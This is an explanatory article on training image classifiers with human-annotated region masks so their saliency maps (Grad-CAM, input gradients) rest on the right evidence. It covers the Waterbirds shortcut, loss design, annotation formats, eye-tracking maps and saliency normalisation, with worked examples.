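# Supervising model explanations with human region annotations in training losses

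## What it means to supervise a model's explanations

Explanation supervision trains a classifier, most often an image classifier, on both the right answer and the part of the input where the evidence for that answer lies. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match labels supplied by people, regardless of which pixels produced the match. In explanation supervision, people also mark regions of the training images as relevant or irrelevant, and an extra loss term compares those marks with a map of the regions that contributed to the network's output.

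### A right answer from the wrong evidence

A bird classifier shows why someone might supervise a model's explanations. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water or forest backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a network can get most answers right from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

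When they trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the usual way, its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%. This problem was not visible in the training accuracy, because the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 difficult ones. It was also hard to see in the average test accuracy, which weights each combination by its share of the unbalanced training set.

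Water in the background is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to name the habitat, the bird would be the shortcut. Some shortcuts exist in the world (waterbirds are found on water more often), while others are accidents of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The same survey lists the other names in use: spurious correlation, confounder, and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was picking up cues from the questioners' faces.

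A network can settle on the water partly because the labels do not rule it out. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) uses Waterbirds-100, a harsher version of the bird data in which background and label agree on every training image. The labels in that set cannot separate the rule "this is a waterbird" from the rule "this is a picture of water". When both rules fit, networks tend to learn the simpler or less noisy feature, according to Steinmann and colleagues, and a background is often simpler than a beak.

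A model can therefore classify a gull at sea correctly from the wrong evidence, and nobody could tell from the answer alone. Someone who has enough pictures of gulls in forests, and knows which pictures they are, can address the problem without using explanations. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% by minimising the loss on the worst-performing group, using a group label for every training image and a strong penalty on large weights. Explanation supervision instead relies on an annotator to mark where the evidence is in a picture, and doesn't require the images to be sorted by background.

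### Saliency maps

A person's marks can be compared with a model's saliency map, which gives each region of an input a score that should reflect how much the region contributed to the model's output. Procedures that compute saliency maps are called attribution methods, and two of them, input gradients and Grad-CAM, recur throughout this literature.

The reasoning behind input gradients starts from a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore took the absolute derivative at each pixel as its saliency. Write $y_c$ for the score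 of class $c$ and $x_{ijk}$ for colour channel $k$ of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. Then

$$S_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A pixel's saliency is high if a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. One backward pass through the network computes the whole saliency map.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned feature occurs. The method first averages the derivatives of the class score over all $Z$ cells of a feature map, which gives one importance weight per map, and then adds up the maps with those weights:

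$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the class. The map is coarse, a 14 by 14 grid for the VGG network, but it differs between classes. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues observed that pixel-level gradient maps look nearly identical for different classes.

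As an invented example, suppose a picture of a gull at sea is divided into four regions: head, wing, water and sky. The model's last layer has only two feature maps. The first responds to bird-like texture, with values of 2 on the head, 1 on the wing, 0 on the water and a stray 1 on the sky. The second responds to ripples, with a value of 2 on the water and 0 elsewhere. If the importance weights for the class "waterbird" are 1 for the first map and 2 for the second, Grad-CAM gives the raw saliency below. An annotator then marks the head as relevant and the water as irrelevant, and leaves the wing and sky unmarked.

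| Region | Raw saliency | Annotator's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | relevant |
| Wing | 1 | none |
| Water | 4 | irrelevant |
| Sky | 1 | none |

The network's answer, "waterbird", is right. Half of the total saliency of 8 lies on the water.

For training, it matters more that both attribution methods are differentiable than how their maps look. The derivatives and activations in the two formulas depend on the network's weights, so software can differentiate them with respect to those weights and work out how to change each weight to reduce the saliency on the water. Rao and colleagues leave non-differentiable attribution methods out of their comparison for this reason. The method also needs to be fast enough to run repeatedly during training. LIME, a popular method for inspecting finished models, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. In *Right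 for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) note that this can take too much computation to explain a whole dataset at every training iteration.

Many papers use "attention" for both saliency maps and a transformer's attention weights, which are different things. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) trains on Grad-CAM maps and describes the goal as aligning "model attention" with the regions that experts marked. In the survey *Going Beyond XAI*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) state that they use "rationale", "attention" and "saliency maps" interchangeably. Attention weights are numbers that a transformer's attention layers use to set how much each position in the input draws on the others, so they are part of the network's computation. A saliency map is a measurement of a network's computation, made for a chosen class, and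 Selvaraju and colleagues obtained such maps from convolutional networks with no attention layers. Some methods treat attention weights as a saliency map, but that is a choice of attribution method and needs its own justification.

### The joint objective and one training step

With a differentiable map in hand, the training objective is short. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give what is now the standard form, which in the present notation reads

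$$L = L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \, L_{\text{exp}}\big(S, E\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $S$ is the saliency map and $E$ is the human annotation. The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual one, such as cross-entropy. The explanation loss $L_{\text{exp}}$ is large when the map and the annotation disagree, and most of the methods differ in how they define it. Gao and colleagues include a third term, which needs no annotation, for general properties of a good map, such as sparsity.

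The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the prediction loss. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is very large, the network can lower the total loss by improving its explanation maps while its predictions get worse. No single value suits every case, because the two losses are in different units. Ross and colleagues advise choosing $\lambda$ so that the two terms have similar orders of magnitude, which meant 1,000 in most of their experiments.

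One step of training then goes as follows.

1. The network processes a batch of images and outputs class scores, from which the program computes the prediction loss.
2. For each annotated image, the program picks the class to explain, normally the correct one. A picture with several correct classes would need a separate backward pass for each, so Rao and colleagues draw one of them at random.
3. A backward pass from that class score produces the saliency map.
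4. The program compares the map with the annotation, usually after rescaling it, and computes the explanation loss. Images without annotations contribute nothing here. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which applies the method to medical images, likewise skips every pair of image and class that lacks an annotated box.
5. The program adds the two losses, differentiates the sum with respect to the network's weights, going back through the computation of the map as well, and updates the weights.

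In the gull picture, suppose the explanation loss penalizes the 4 on the water. An update can reduce the penalty by weakening the link between the ripple feature and the class "waterbird". If the importance weight of that feature drops from 2 to 1, the map changes from 2, 1, 4, 1 to 2, 1, 2, 1. The score for "waterbird" also drops, since the ripples supplied part of it, and the prediction loss goes up. Later updates are meant to bring that loss back down by strengthening other features that separate waterbirds from landbirds, ideally features of the bird. The annotations are needed only during training, and the finished model takes an image and returns a label like any other classifier.

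### Measuring the agreement

Two numbers are common for localisation, the agreement between a saliency map and the annotated regions. Both need a relevance mask $F$, which is 1 where a person marked a region as relevant and 0 elsewhere. Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a yes-or-no selection $T$ by keeping only the regions above some threshold:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|T \cap F|}{|T \cup F|}$$

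The energy share skips the threshold and asks what fraction of the positive saliency $S^+$ falls inside the relevant region, with the sums running over all regions $r$:

$$\text{Energy share} = \frac{\sum_r F_r S^+_r}{\sum_r S^+_r}$$

Papers also call the energy share the energy-based pointing game score (EPG) or relevance mass accuracy. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The IoU and the energy share can disagree, as the gull example shows. With a threshold that keeps every region scoring 2 or more, $T$ contains the head and the water, but only the head is in the mask, so the IoU is 1/2. At a threshold of 3, $T$ contains only the water and the IoU is 0. At a threshold of 1, $T$ contains all four regions and the IoU is 1/4. Because the IoU depends on the threshold, Rao and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out images. The energy share of the original map is 2/8, or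 0.25, at any threshold. The update that halved the saliency on the water raises the energy share to 2/6, about 0.33, but leaves the IoU at a threshold of 2 unchanged.

The thresholding also makes IoU unsuitable as a training loss, because a small change in the map usually leaves $T$ unchanged. The energy share doesn't have this problem. Neither number measures faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the output depends on. Dembinsky and colleagues found that localisation can improve with little change in the evidence a model relies on.

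### Origins and names

The idea is older than saliency maps for deep networks. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used film reviews in which an annotator had highlighted the phrases that justified a positive or negative verdict. They made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a linear support vector machine to be less confident about each copy than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2% at the largest training size, and for three of the four annotators they timed, marking the phrases only roughly doubled the work of labelling. Simonyan and colleagues ended their 2013 paper with a plan to incorporate saliency maps into learning. In 2017 Ross and colleagues used a loss that penalized input gradients in regions annotators had marked as irrelevant. Other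 researchers let users correct models interactively. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, trace this approach to EluciDebug, a prototype that showed people which words an email classifier relied on and let them adjust the weights directly.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) turned the conversation into a general loop called CAIPI. The learner selects an unlabelled example, predicts its label and shows the user an explanation of the prediction. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If both label and explanation are right, the user does nothing. CAIPI adds a new case, where the label is right but the explanation is wrong. The user then points out the components that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. CAIPI makes several copies of the example with those components randomised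 or replaced, keeps the label, adds the copies to the training set and refits the model. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough. CAIPI changes the data, not the loss, although Teso and Kersting mention that constraints on input gradients could replace the copies and may work better.

This family of methods has several names, each with a slightly different scope. "Explanatory interactive learning", Teso and Kersting's term, implies that a person responds round by round. Rao and colleagues use "model guidance" to mean a loss on the saliency map with annotations collected beforehand. "Explanation-guided learning", the term Gao and colleagues chose for their survey, is the broadest. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to include methods that never compute a saliency map during training and use the annotations only to blank out parts of the image.

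## How people mark relevant and irrelevant regions

In the joint objective, the human annotation has to be an array with one number for each region of the saliency map. Annotators draw around a bird, drag a box over it, look at it while a device tracks their eyes, or answer a question about it, and software converts the result into that array. The choices made in this conversion change what the network learns.

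### From a drawing to a signed mask

Outlines are the most direct form of annotation. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) gave an annotator a line-drawing tool to mark the areas a model should have used. The drawing becomes a binary mask, with 1 for each pixel in a marked area and 0 elsewhere, and their method, GRADIA, fine-tunes a trained network on such masks. Scribbles, used in an earlier framework called HAICS, are quicker because a few strokes replace a closed boundary. Bounding boxes need only two corners. Rao and colleagues chose them over segmentation masks, which trace an object pixel by pixel, because boxes are much cheaper to collect, but a box around a flying gull also contains the sky between its wings.

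All of these tools can mark both relevant and irrelevant regions, although many projects collect only the relevant ones. *Visual Attention Prompted Prediction and Learning* gives cancer imaging as an example where both are easy to collect, since a clinician can quickly sketch which areas matter for the diagnosis and which do not.

A framework called RES keeps the two kinds of mark apart. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, pair the relevance mask $F$ with an irrelevance mask $C$, which is 1 where a person marked a region as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting one from the other gives a signed mask:

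$$H = F - C$$

In $H$, +1 means relevant, −1 means irrelevant, and 0 means that nobody marked the region. For the gull at sea, the annotator marked the head as relevant and the water as irrelevant, which gives the following three masks.

| Region | Raw saliency | F | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Wing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sky | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

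If careless strokes mark the same pixel as both relevant and irrelevant, the subtraction cancels the marks, and the pixel looks unmarked.

### What a zero means

$F$ is 0 for both the wing, which the annotator didn't mark, and the water, which the annotator considered irrelevant, so $F$ alone can't distinguish the two cases. A program that receives only $F$ often treats everything outside the marked region as irrelevant by setting $C = 1 - F$. The signed mask for the gull then becomes +1, −1, −1, −1. Of the 8 units of saliency, 6 now count as misplaced instead of 4, and one of the extra units lies on the wing, which is a reasonable part of the bird for the model to use.

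In *RES*, Gao and colleagues observe that people tend to mark only enough regions to convince someone else of the answer, rather than search for every relevant one. In their example, an annotator circled some of the wildflowers in a nature photograph but missed one. A loss that treats the missed flower as background discourages the network from using valid evidence. The RES loss therefore multiplies every comparison by an indicator that is 1 where the annotation $H \neq 0$ and 0 where $H = 0$, so unmarked pixels add nothing to the loss whether or not the network uses them.

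That freedom is a problem when annotators mark only relevant regions. $C$ is then zero everywhere, the indicator removes everything outside $F$, and no term restrains the saliency on the water. Whether unmarked areas should count as irrelevant depends on what the annotator was asked to do. If the task was to enclose the whole bird, the area outside the outline is background, but if it was to point out some evidence, the relevance of that area is unknown.

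Papers also differ in what a 1 in the mask means. In the loss of Ross and colleagues, the annotation marks irrelevant pixels, so the penalty applies only to pixels marked 1. Rao and colleagues use a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the bounding box, so they replaced the original mask with $1 - M$ when they adapted the same loss. GradMask, another method that penalises saliency on the background, also starts from a map of relevant pixels. Both kinds of mask are arrays of zeros and ones with the same shape, so loading one in place of the other raises no error but trains the network to avoid the relevant region.

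Even with a fixed convention, the right mask depends on the task. Rao and colleagues trained some networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds, with the inside of the bird's box as the relevant region. They trained others on the same pictures to tell land from water, using the area outside the box instead.

### Fitting the mask to the saliency map

A box or outline has the same resolution as the photograph, but a Grad-CAM map may have only 14 by 14 cells. The program has to resize the annotation to the map's grid before comparing the two.

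The training program first transforms the mask in the same way as the image. For example, a common preparation for convolutional networks is to resize each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224. The crop removes 16 pixels from each side, so a box that ran horizontally from pixel 56 to pixel 152 now runs from 40 to 136. Many training programs also use random crops and mirror images to vary the data, and these changes must be applied to the mask too.

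The program then shrinks the mask from 224 pixels wide to 14 columns, so each column covers 16 pixels. The box covers half of the third column, all of the fourth to the eighth, and half of the ninth. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026) uses nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the value of one pixel into each cell. The two half-covered columns become entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant, depending on which pixel the program reads. Averaging over each cell would give them a value of 0.5. For a large bird, the choice of method only affects the edges of the marked region, but with nearest-neighbour interpolation a beak 10 pixels wide can fall between the sampled pixels and disappear from the mask.

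Photographs with several correct labels need a separate mask for each label. People and bicycles often appear together, so a network may treat a person as evidence for "bicycle". If one mask covered both the rider and the bicycle, saliency on the rider would count as correct for "bicycle", and training would preserve the shortcut. Rao and colleagues therefore build one mask per class from all of that class's bounding boxes in the picture, and compare it only with the saliency map for that class. The chest X-ray study *Learning from the Right Regions* does the same for each disease.

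The label also affects what people mark in tasks less concrete than finding objects. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) pairs human masks with labels for how a picture is composed, such as "diagonal" or "triangle". A U-Net, a network that outputs a mask, scored higher for all five labels when it received the label along with the picture. For "horizontal", the score rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The marks on a photograph evidently depend on the label, so storing a mask without its label loses information.

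### Eye tracking and maps averaged over several people

The simplest way to combine several people's annotations of one picture is to average them. If three of four people mark the gull's head, the head gets 0.75, and $F$ becomes a map of fractions instead of zeros and ones. The average does not record who disagreed with whom, so *MAGI* (2023), a method for medical images, models the annotators separately.

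Eye tracking also produces fractional values, and it requires no drawing. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, built such maps from recordings of experts and non-experts examining photographs of irises. They corrected each person's gaze positions for calibration errors, blurred the points into a continuous heatmap, and then averaged the heatmaps over all viewers. Because eyes jitter and wander, they also made a second set of maps after removing isolated fixations with a clustering algorithm.

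VISER compares these maps with other kinds of human and automatic annotation on the same network. The task is to detect attacks on iris scanners that use fake irises, such as printouts, glass eyes and textured contact lenses. Dowling and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on the usual prediction loss plus the squared difference between its saliency map and a target map, and varied only the source of the target map. For each of seven types of attack or anomaly, they trained the network without that type and tested it on that type, 12 times. The score is the share of attacks that the network accepts at a threshold where it wrongly rejects 1% of real irises. The test is hard, since a network trained without any explanation loss accepted 77.8% of attacks on average.

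| Source of the target map | Change in share of attacks accepted |
|---|---|
| Automatic segmentation of the iris | +0.012 |
| Hand-drawn, averaged over people | +0.025 |
| Hand-drawn, blurred to match the spread of the eye-tracking maps | +0.011 |
| Hand-drawn, blurred further | +0.014 |
| Eye tracking, whole viewing period | −0.089 |
| Eye tracking, first impression only | −0.082 |
| Eye tracking, whole period, stray fixations removed | −0.086 |
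| Eye tracking, first impression, stray fixations removed | −0.106 |

All four eye-tracking versions reduced the errors, while segmentation and hand-drawn maps slightly increased them. Hand-drawn maps are more concentrated than gaze maps, but blurring them to match did not produce the same benefit, which suggests that concentration does not explain the difference. Removing stray fixations helped only the first-impression maps.

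Still, this is weak evidence that eye-tracking maps are generally better than drawn ones. The two kinds of map come from different studies with different instructions. The people who drew maps had to highlight five regions, and Dowling and colleagues suggest that some may have added unimportant regions to reach five, while others may have needed more. The dataset has only 765 images. Results also varied a lot around the average. All four eye-tracking versions did worse than ordinary training on printouts of eyes with textured lenses, although the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence intervals for the pooled results overlap heavily. The clues to a fake iris can be subtle textures that an examiner looks at but can't outline, so eye tracking may add little for something easy to outline, such as a gull's head.

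### Choosing which images to annotate

Drawing masks for thousands of images is slow, so it makes sense to focus on images where the model is going wrong. Annotating only misclassified images would miss cases like the gull at sea, which the model classifies correctly using the wrong evidence.

In GRADIA, the annotator judges the saliency map as well as checking the model's answer. The map counts as reasonable only if the highlighted area contains the details needed to classify the image and no details unrelated to the class. The images are then sorted into four groups by whether the prediction is correct and whether the map is reasonable. The counts below are for the 750 images that an annotator sorted in the first GRADIA study.

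| | Reasonable saliency | Unreasonable saliency |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct prediction** | 455, no mask needed | 176, draw a mask |
| **Wrong prediction** | 63, draw a mask | 56, draw a mask |

Annotating only the images with wrong predictions would cover 119 images and miss 176 of the 232 with unreasonable saliency. GRADIA can also weight the groups differently. When the saliency is unreasonable but the prediction is already correct, Gao and colleagues suggest giving most of the weight to the explanation loss, which they measure as the distance between map and mask.

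The study used 5,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, half showing women and half showing men. The researchers chose to classify the person's gender because effects are easier to understand with two classes than with many. A network trained on this task can rely on nearby objects, such as kitchenware or snowboards, instead of the person. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 3,500 images and had one annotator sort 750 others and draw masks where needed. They then fine-tuned the network in four ways: with no masks, with masks for the 119 wrong predictions, with masks for the 232 unreasonable saliency maps, and with masks for all 295 images in either category. On the remaining 750 images, three people judged by majority vote whether each saliency map was reasonable, and seven others rated the maps from 1 to 5.

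| Annotated images | Accuracy | IoU with human masks | Saliency judged reasonable | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.13% | 0.23 | 45.2% | 2.82 |
| 119 | 82.53% | 0.32 | 72.4% | 3.68 |
| 232 | 81.86% | 0.34 | 79.5% | 3.81 |
| 295 | 82.93% | 0.36 | 81.6% | 3.97 |

A few hundred masks reduced the number of test images with a correct prediction but unreasonable saliency from 310 to 104. Accuracy rose from 82.13% to 82.93%, a gain of six images out of 750 that was not statistically significant. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a snowboard was probably as useful a clue in testing as in training.

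The results provide less evidence about the selection table itself, because the four conditions differ in how many images have masks as well as in which images have them, and no condition used a random sample of the same size. The first 119 masks, all on misclassified images, brought most of the improvement in IoU. Adding the last 63 masks to the earlier 232 did not significantly change how often people judged the maps reasonable.

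Judgements of whether a map is reasonable are also less stable than the table suggests. The single annotator found 31% of the maps unreasonable before fine-tuning, while the three judges found 55% unreasonable for the network fine-tuned without masks. The images came from the same source, so much of the gap probably reflects differences in how strictly people judged the maps.

Showing people the model's explanation before asking for feedback can influence that feedback. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) studied people who taught a model by labelling examples it had selected, with explanations that listed each feature's importance. Seeing the explanations helped people judge how far to trust the model and prompted richer feedback, but it also added mental work and anchored people to the model's judgement. An annotator who sees a heatmap over the gull's wing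 and the water might likewise accept the wing and never consider the head.

### Yes-or-no judgements in place of masks

In CRAYON, annotators answer a yes-no question about a saliency map instead of drawing regions. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, computed a Grad-CAM map for each training image and showed it to two crowdworkers. For Waterbirds, the question was "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" A map counted as relevant if both workers answered yes and irrelevant if both answered no. If they disagreed, CRAYON did not use the image to guide saliency.

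A single yes or no becomes an array with the help of the stored map. Write $S$ for the map that people judged, $S'$ for the map of the network during fine-tuning, and divide each by its largest value. The loss for one image is

$$\sum_r S'_r\,(1 - S_r) \ \text{ after a yes}, \qquad \sum_r S'_r\, S_r \ \text{ after a no}$$

The new map should stay where the old one was after a yes answer and move elsewhere after a no. In effect, the irrelevance mask $C$ is $1 - S$ after a yes and $S$ after a no, with fractional values instead of zeros and ones.

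The annotation shortcut doesn't record which part of a highlight is wrong. In the gull example, the raw saliency of 2, 1, 4 and 1 becomes 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0.25. Only 3 of the 8 raw units lie on the bird, so both crowdworkers would presumably answer no. The loss then correctly penalises the water most, but it also penalises the head twice as much as the sky.

Lee and colleagues' results on Waterbirds are consistent with this. The original ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 28.4%. CRAYON raised it to 72.3% with both kinds of answer, 67.4% with only the yeses and 46.6% with only the noes. The method therefore works best when the original network attends to the bird in at least some pictures. With only 500 of the 4,795 training images annotated, worst-group accuracy was still 69.7%. Using the same judged maps on ConvNeXt networks, which have a different design, also raised their average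 worst-group accuracy, from 66.2% to 76.7%.

Methods that used more detailed annotations did worse in the same comparison. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 54.0% for the loss of Ross and colleagues with maps of irrelevant pixels, 60.9% for GRADIA and 66.4% for a method that uses bounding boxes. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between binary masks and continuous saliency maps. They may be right, but each method also used its own loss, so the experiment cannot show that yes-or-no annotations are better than masks. On a face dataset where hair colour predicts smiling, CRAYON's lead was much larger, at 83.3% against at most 42.2% for those three methods. The researchers made the masks for this dataset themselves, marking the eyes and mouth at fixed positions, and the boxes around those masks also included the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls.

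A second version of CRAYON uses no saliency maps during training. For Waterbirds, crowdworkers looked at image patches that strongly activated each neuron in the network's second-to-last layer and said whether the patches showed the bird. CRAYON then removed the 1,034 of 2,048 neurons whose patches were judged not to show it and retrained the last layer. Worst-group accuracy reached 69.0%, and combining the two versions gave 76.0%.

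### Masks without annotators

Other researchers have tried to remove the annotator entirely. DeepFuse, the annotation system in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), is made for people but also includes automatic annotation. It builds on GRADIA's four groups.

A general segmentation model such as Segment Anything (SAM) can outline the things in a picture, but its outlines don't show which of them are relevant to the task. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of dogs in which the segmentation mostly covers the surroundings. When they used SAM's masks as training targets on the four photo collections of the VLCS benchmark, accuracy on each was 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points lower than with no explanation loss. They interpret the experiment as support for external masks in general, but these four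 accuracy figures don't support that conclusion.

Their alternative, ALIGN, learns the masks. A small second network, the masker, produces a soft mask $M$ for each image $x$, and its main objective is to bring the following difference close to 1:

$$f_y(x \odot M) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M)\big)$$

Here $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, and $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. This probability should be high when the input is only the part of the image the mask keeps, and low when the input is only the rest. Two other terms keep the mask small and smooth. After a warm-up in which only the classifier is trained, training alternates between updating the masker and updating the classifier, whose saliency map has to match the current mask.

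ALIGN raised accuracy on three of the VLCS collections by at most 1.3 points and lowered it slightly on the fourth, compared with the same training without an explanation loss. When Hong and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 pairings. On Caltech101, it raised accuracy by 6.6 points when the model was trained on LabelMe but lowered it by 7.6 points when the model was trained on SUN09.

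ALIGN's objective uses only information from the classifier and the labels. If the classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, a mask that selects the water would satisfy the objective well, because the classifier is confident when shown the water and unsure when shown only the bird. The explanation loss would then reinforce the shortcut. A person who marks the bird's head supplies the information missing from a dataset in which every waterbird is on water.

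Vision-language models add some outside knowledge because they have learned to connect pictures with words. *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) used one such model, WeCLIP+, to make masks for two sets of handwritten digits with built-in shortcuts. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch near the edge of the image reveals the digit. Ordinary training reached 52.8% accuracy on the test set, the machine-made masks reached 96.2%, and three methods that depend on human-specified guidance reached between 97.2% and 99.0%. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are reversed in the test. The machine-made masks reached 64.9%, compared with 0.1% for both ordinary training and the loss of Ross and colleagues.

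In both cases, people no longer had to mark each image, but they still had to decide, once for the whole dataset, what counted as evidence. For DecoyMNIST, the researchers already knew about the shortcut, so they prompted WeCLIP+ to treat "corner", "patch" and "box" as background. For ColoredMNIST, they reduced each mask to a thin band along the edge of the digit, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels and an ordinary mask of the digit would not favour shape.

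Yang applied the approach to Waterbirds, using class names as foreground words and common surroundings as background words. WeCLIP+ makes a first map by running Grad-CAM on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then refines it with features from a second image model. The program computes all masks once, before training the classifier, and the stored files for Waterbirds take up only 19 megabytes.

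The classifier's target then comes from another network's saliency map. If CLIP associates gulls with the sea, its maps may include some of the water, and the classifier will learn to match them. Yang and colleagues list this inherited bias as a limitation and suggest using several teacher models, which would help only if the models did not share the association. A word prompt is also a poor substitute for an expert when the evidence has no everyday name, as with the texture that separates a real iris from a good print.

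## Putting saliency maps on a fixed scale

A mask contains zeros and ones, but raw saliency has no fixed unit. In the gull picture, the head scores 2 and the water 4, and neither number is high or low in itself. Most training programs therefore normalise the saliency map (rescale it to a fixed range) before comparing it with the mask.

### Why raw saliency doesn't fit a mask

Raw saliency varies in scale from image to image. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, examined class activation maps, which weight the last layer's feature maps by the classifier's weights and are the predecessor of Grad-CAM. The lowest value in such a map is usually negative, and the highest can be very small or very large.

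The scale also drifts during training. If every weight in the final layer grows tenfold, the class scores and the Grad-CAM map grow tenfold too, but the ranking of the classes stays the same. Ordinary training tends to raise the scores, because wider gaps between them lower the cross-entropy.

Suppose an explanation loss sums the squared differences between the raw gull map (2, 1, 4, 1) and the relevance mask (1, 0, 0, 0), giving 1 + 1 + 16 + 1 = 19. Dividing the whole map by 10 reduces the loss to 0.82, although half of the saliency is still on the water. A network could thus eliminate much of this loss by shrinking its scores, without shifting any saliency to the bird. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* gives a similar reason for normalising, which is that differences in raw scale between images and between training steps can otherwise dominate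 the explanation loss.

Some published losses have no step that puts the saliency map on a fixed scale. *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced GAIN, an early method that subtracts the mask directly from the Grad-CAM map and squares the difference.

### Four ways to rescale a map

Write $S_r$ for the raw saliency of region $r$, and let $q$ run over all regions of the same map. The first two formulas divide by the maximum and apply min-max scaling:

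$$\frac{S_r}{\max_q S_q}, \qquad \frac{S_r - \min_q S_q}{\max_q S_q - \min_q S_q}$$

The other two divide by the sum and by the largest absolute value:

$$\frac{S_r}{\sum_q S_q}, \qquad \frac{S_r}{\max_q |S_q|}$$

| Normalisation | Head | Wing | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Divide by the maximum | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Min-max | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
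| Divide by the largest absolute value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last formula differs from the first only for attribution methods that produce negative values. If the wing counted against the class, with a raw score of −2, the map (2, −2, 4, 1) would become (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0.25). The scaled values keep their signs and lie between −1 and 1.

In RES, Gao and colleagues divide each map by its maximum, as CRAYON does. In GRADIA, they use min-max scaling to put the model's map and the annotator's on the same scale. Both chest X-ray studies, *Explanation-Aware Learning* and *Learning from the Right Regions*, also use min-max scaling. Rao and colleagues use three of the formulas, depending on the loss. For the two losses that compare a map with a mask pixel by pixel, they divide positive saliency by its maximum. For their version of Ross and colleagues' loss, they divide by the largest absolute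 value. Their own Energy loss is the negative of the energy share, so it divides by the sum.

Dividing by the maximum and min-max scaling give the same result whenever the lowest value in the map is 0, which is common with Grad-CAM because of its ReLU. The gull map has no zero, so min-max scaling subtracts 1 from every region and removes the saliency on the sky. It can also remove much larger values. The raw map (12, 11, 14, 11) also becomes (0.33, 0, 1, 0), although its sky has nearly as much saliency as its water.

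A single very low value has the opposite effect. Min-max scaling turns the signed map (2, −2, 4, 1) into (0.67, 0, 1, 0.5), so the sky rises from 0 to 0.5 even though its raw saliency is still 1. Kim and colleagues observed this in trained classifiers that they used to draw boxes around objects. When one spot in a map was exceptionally low, the rest of the map rose above the threshold, and the box covered almost the whole image. On bird photographs, plain class activation maps scored 61.1% with min-max scaling and 62.4% with division by the maximum, averaged over three networks and three standards of overlap. Subtracting a low percentile instead of the minimum gave 64.3%. The maps were rescaled only after training, so these figures measure the distortion, not its effect on an explanation loss.

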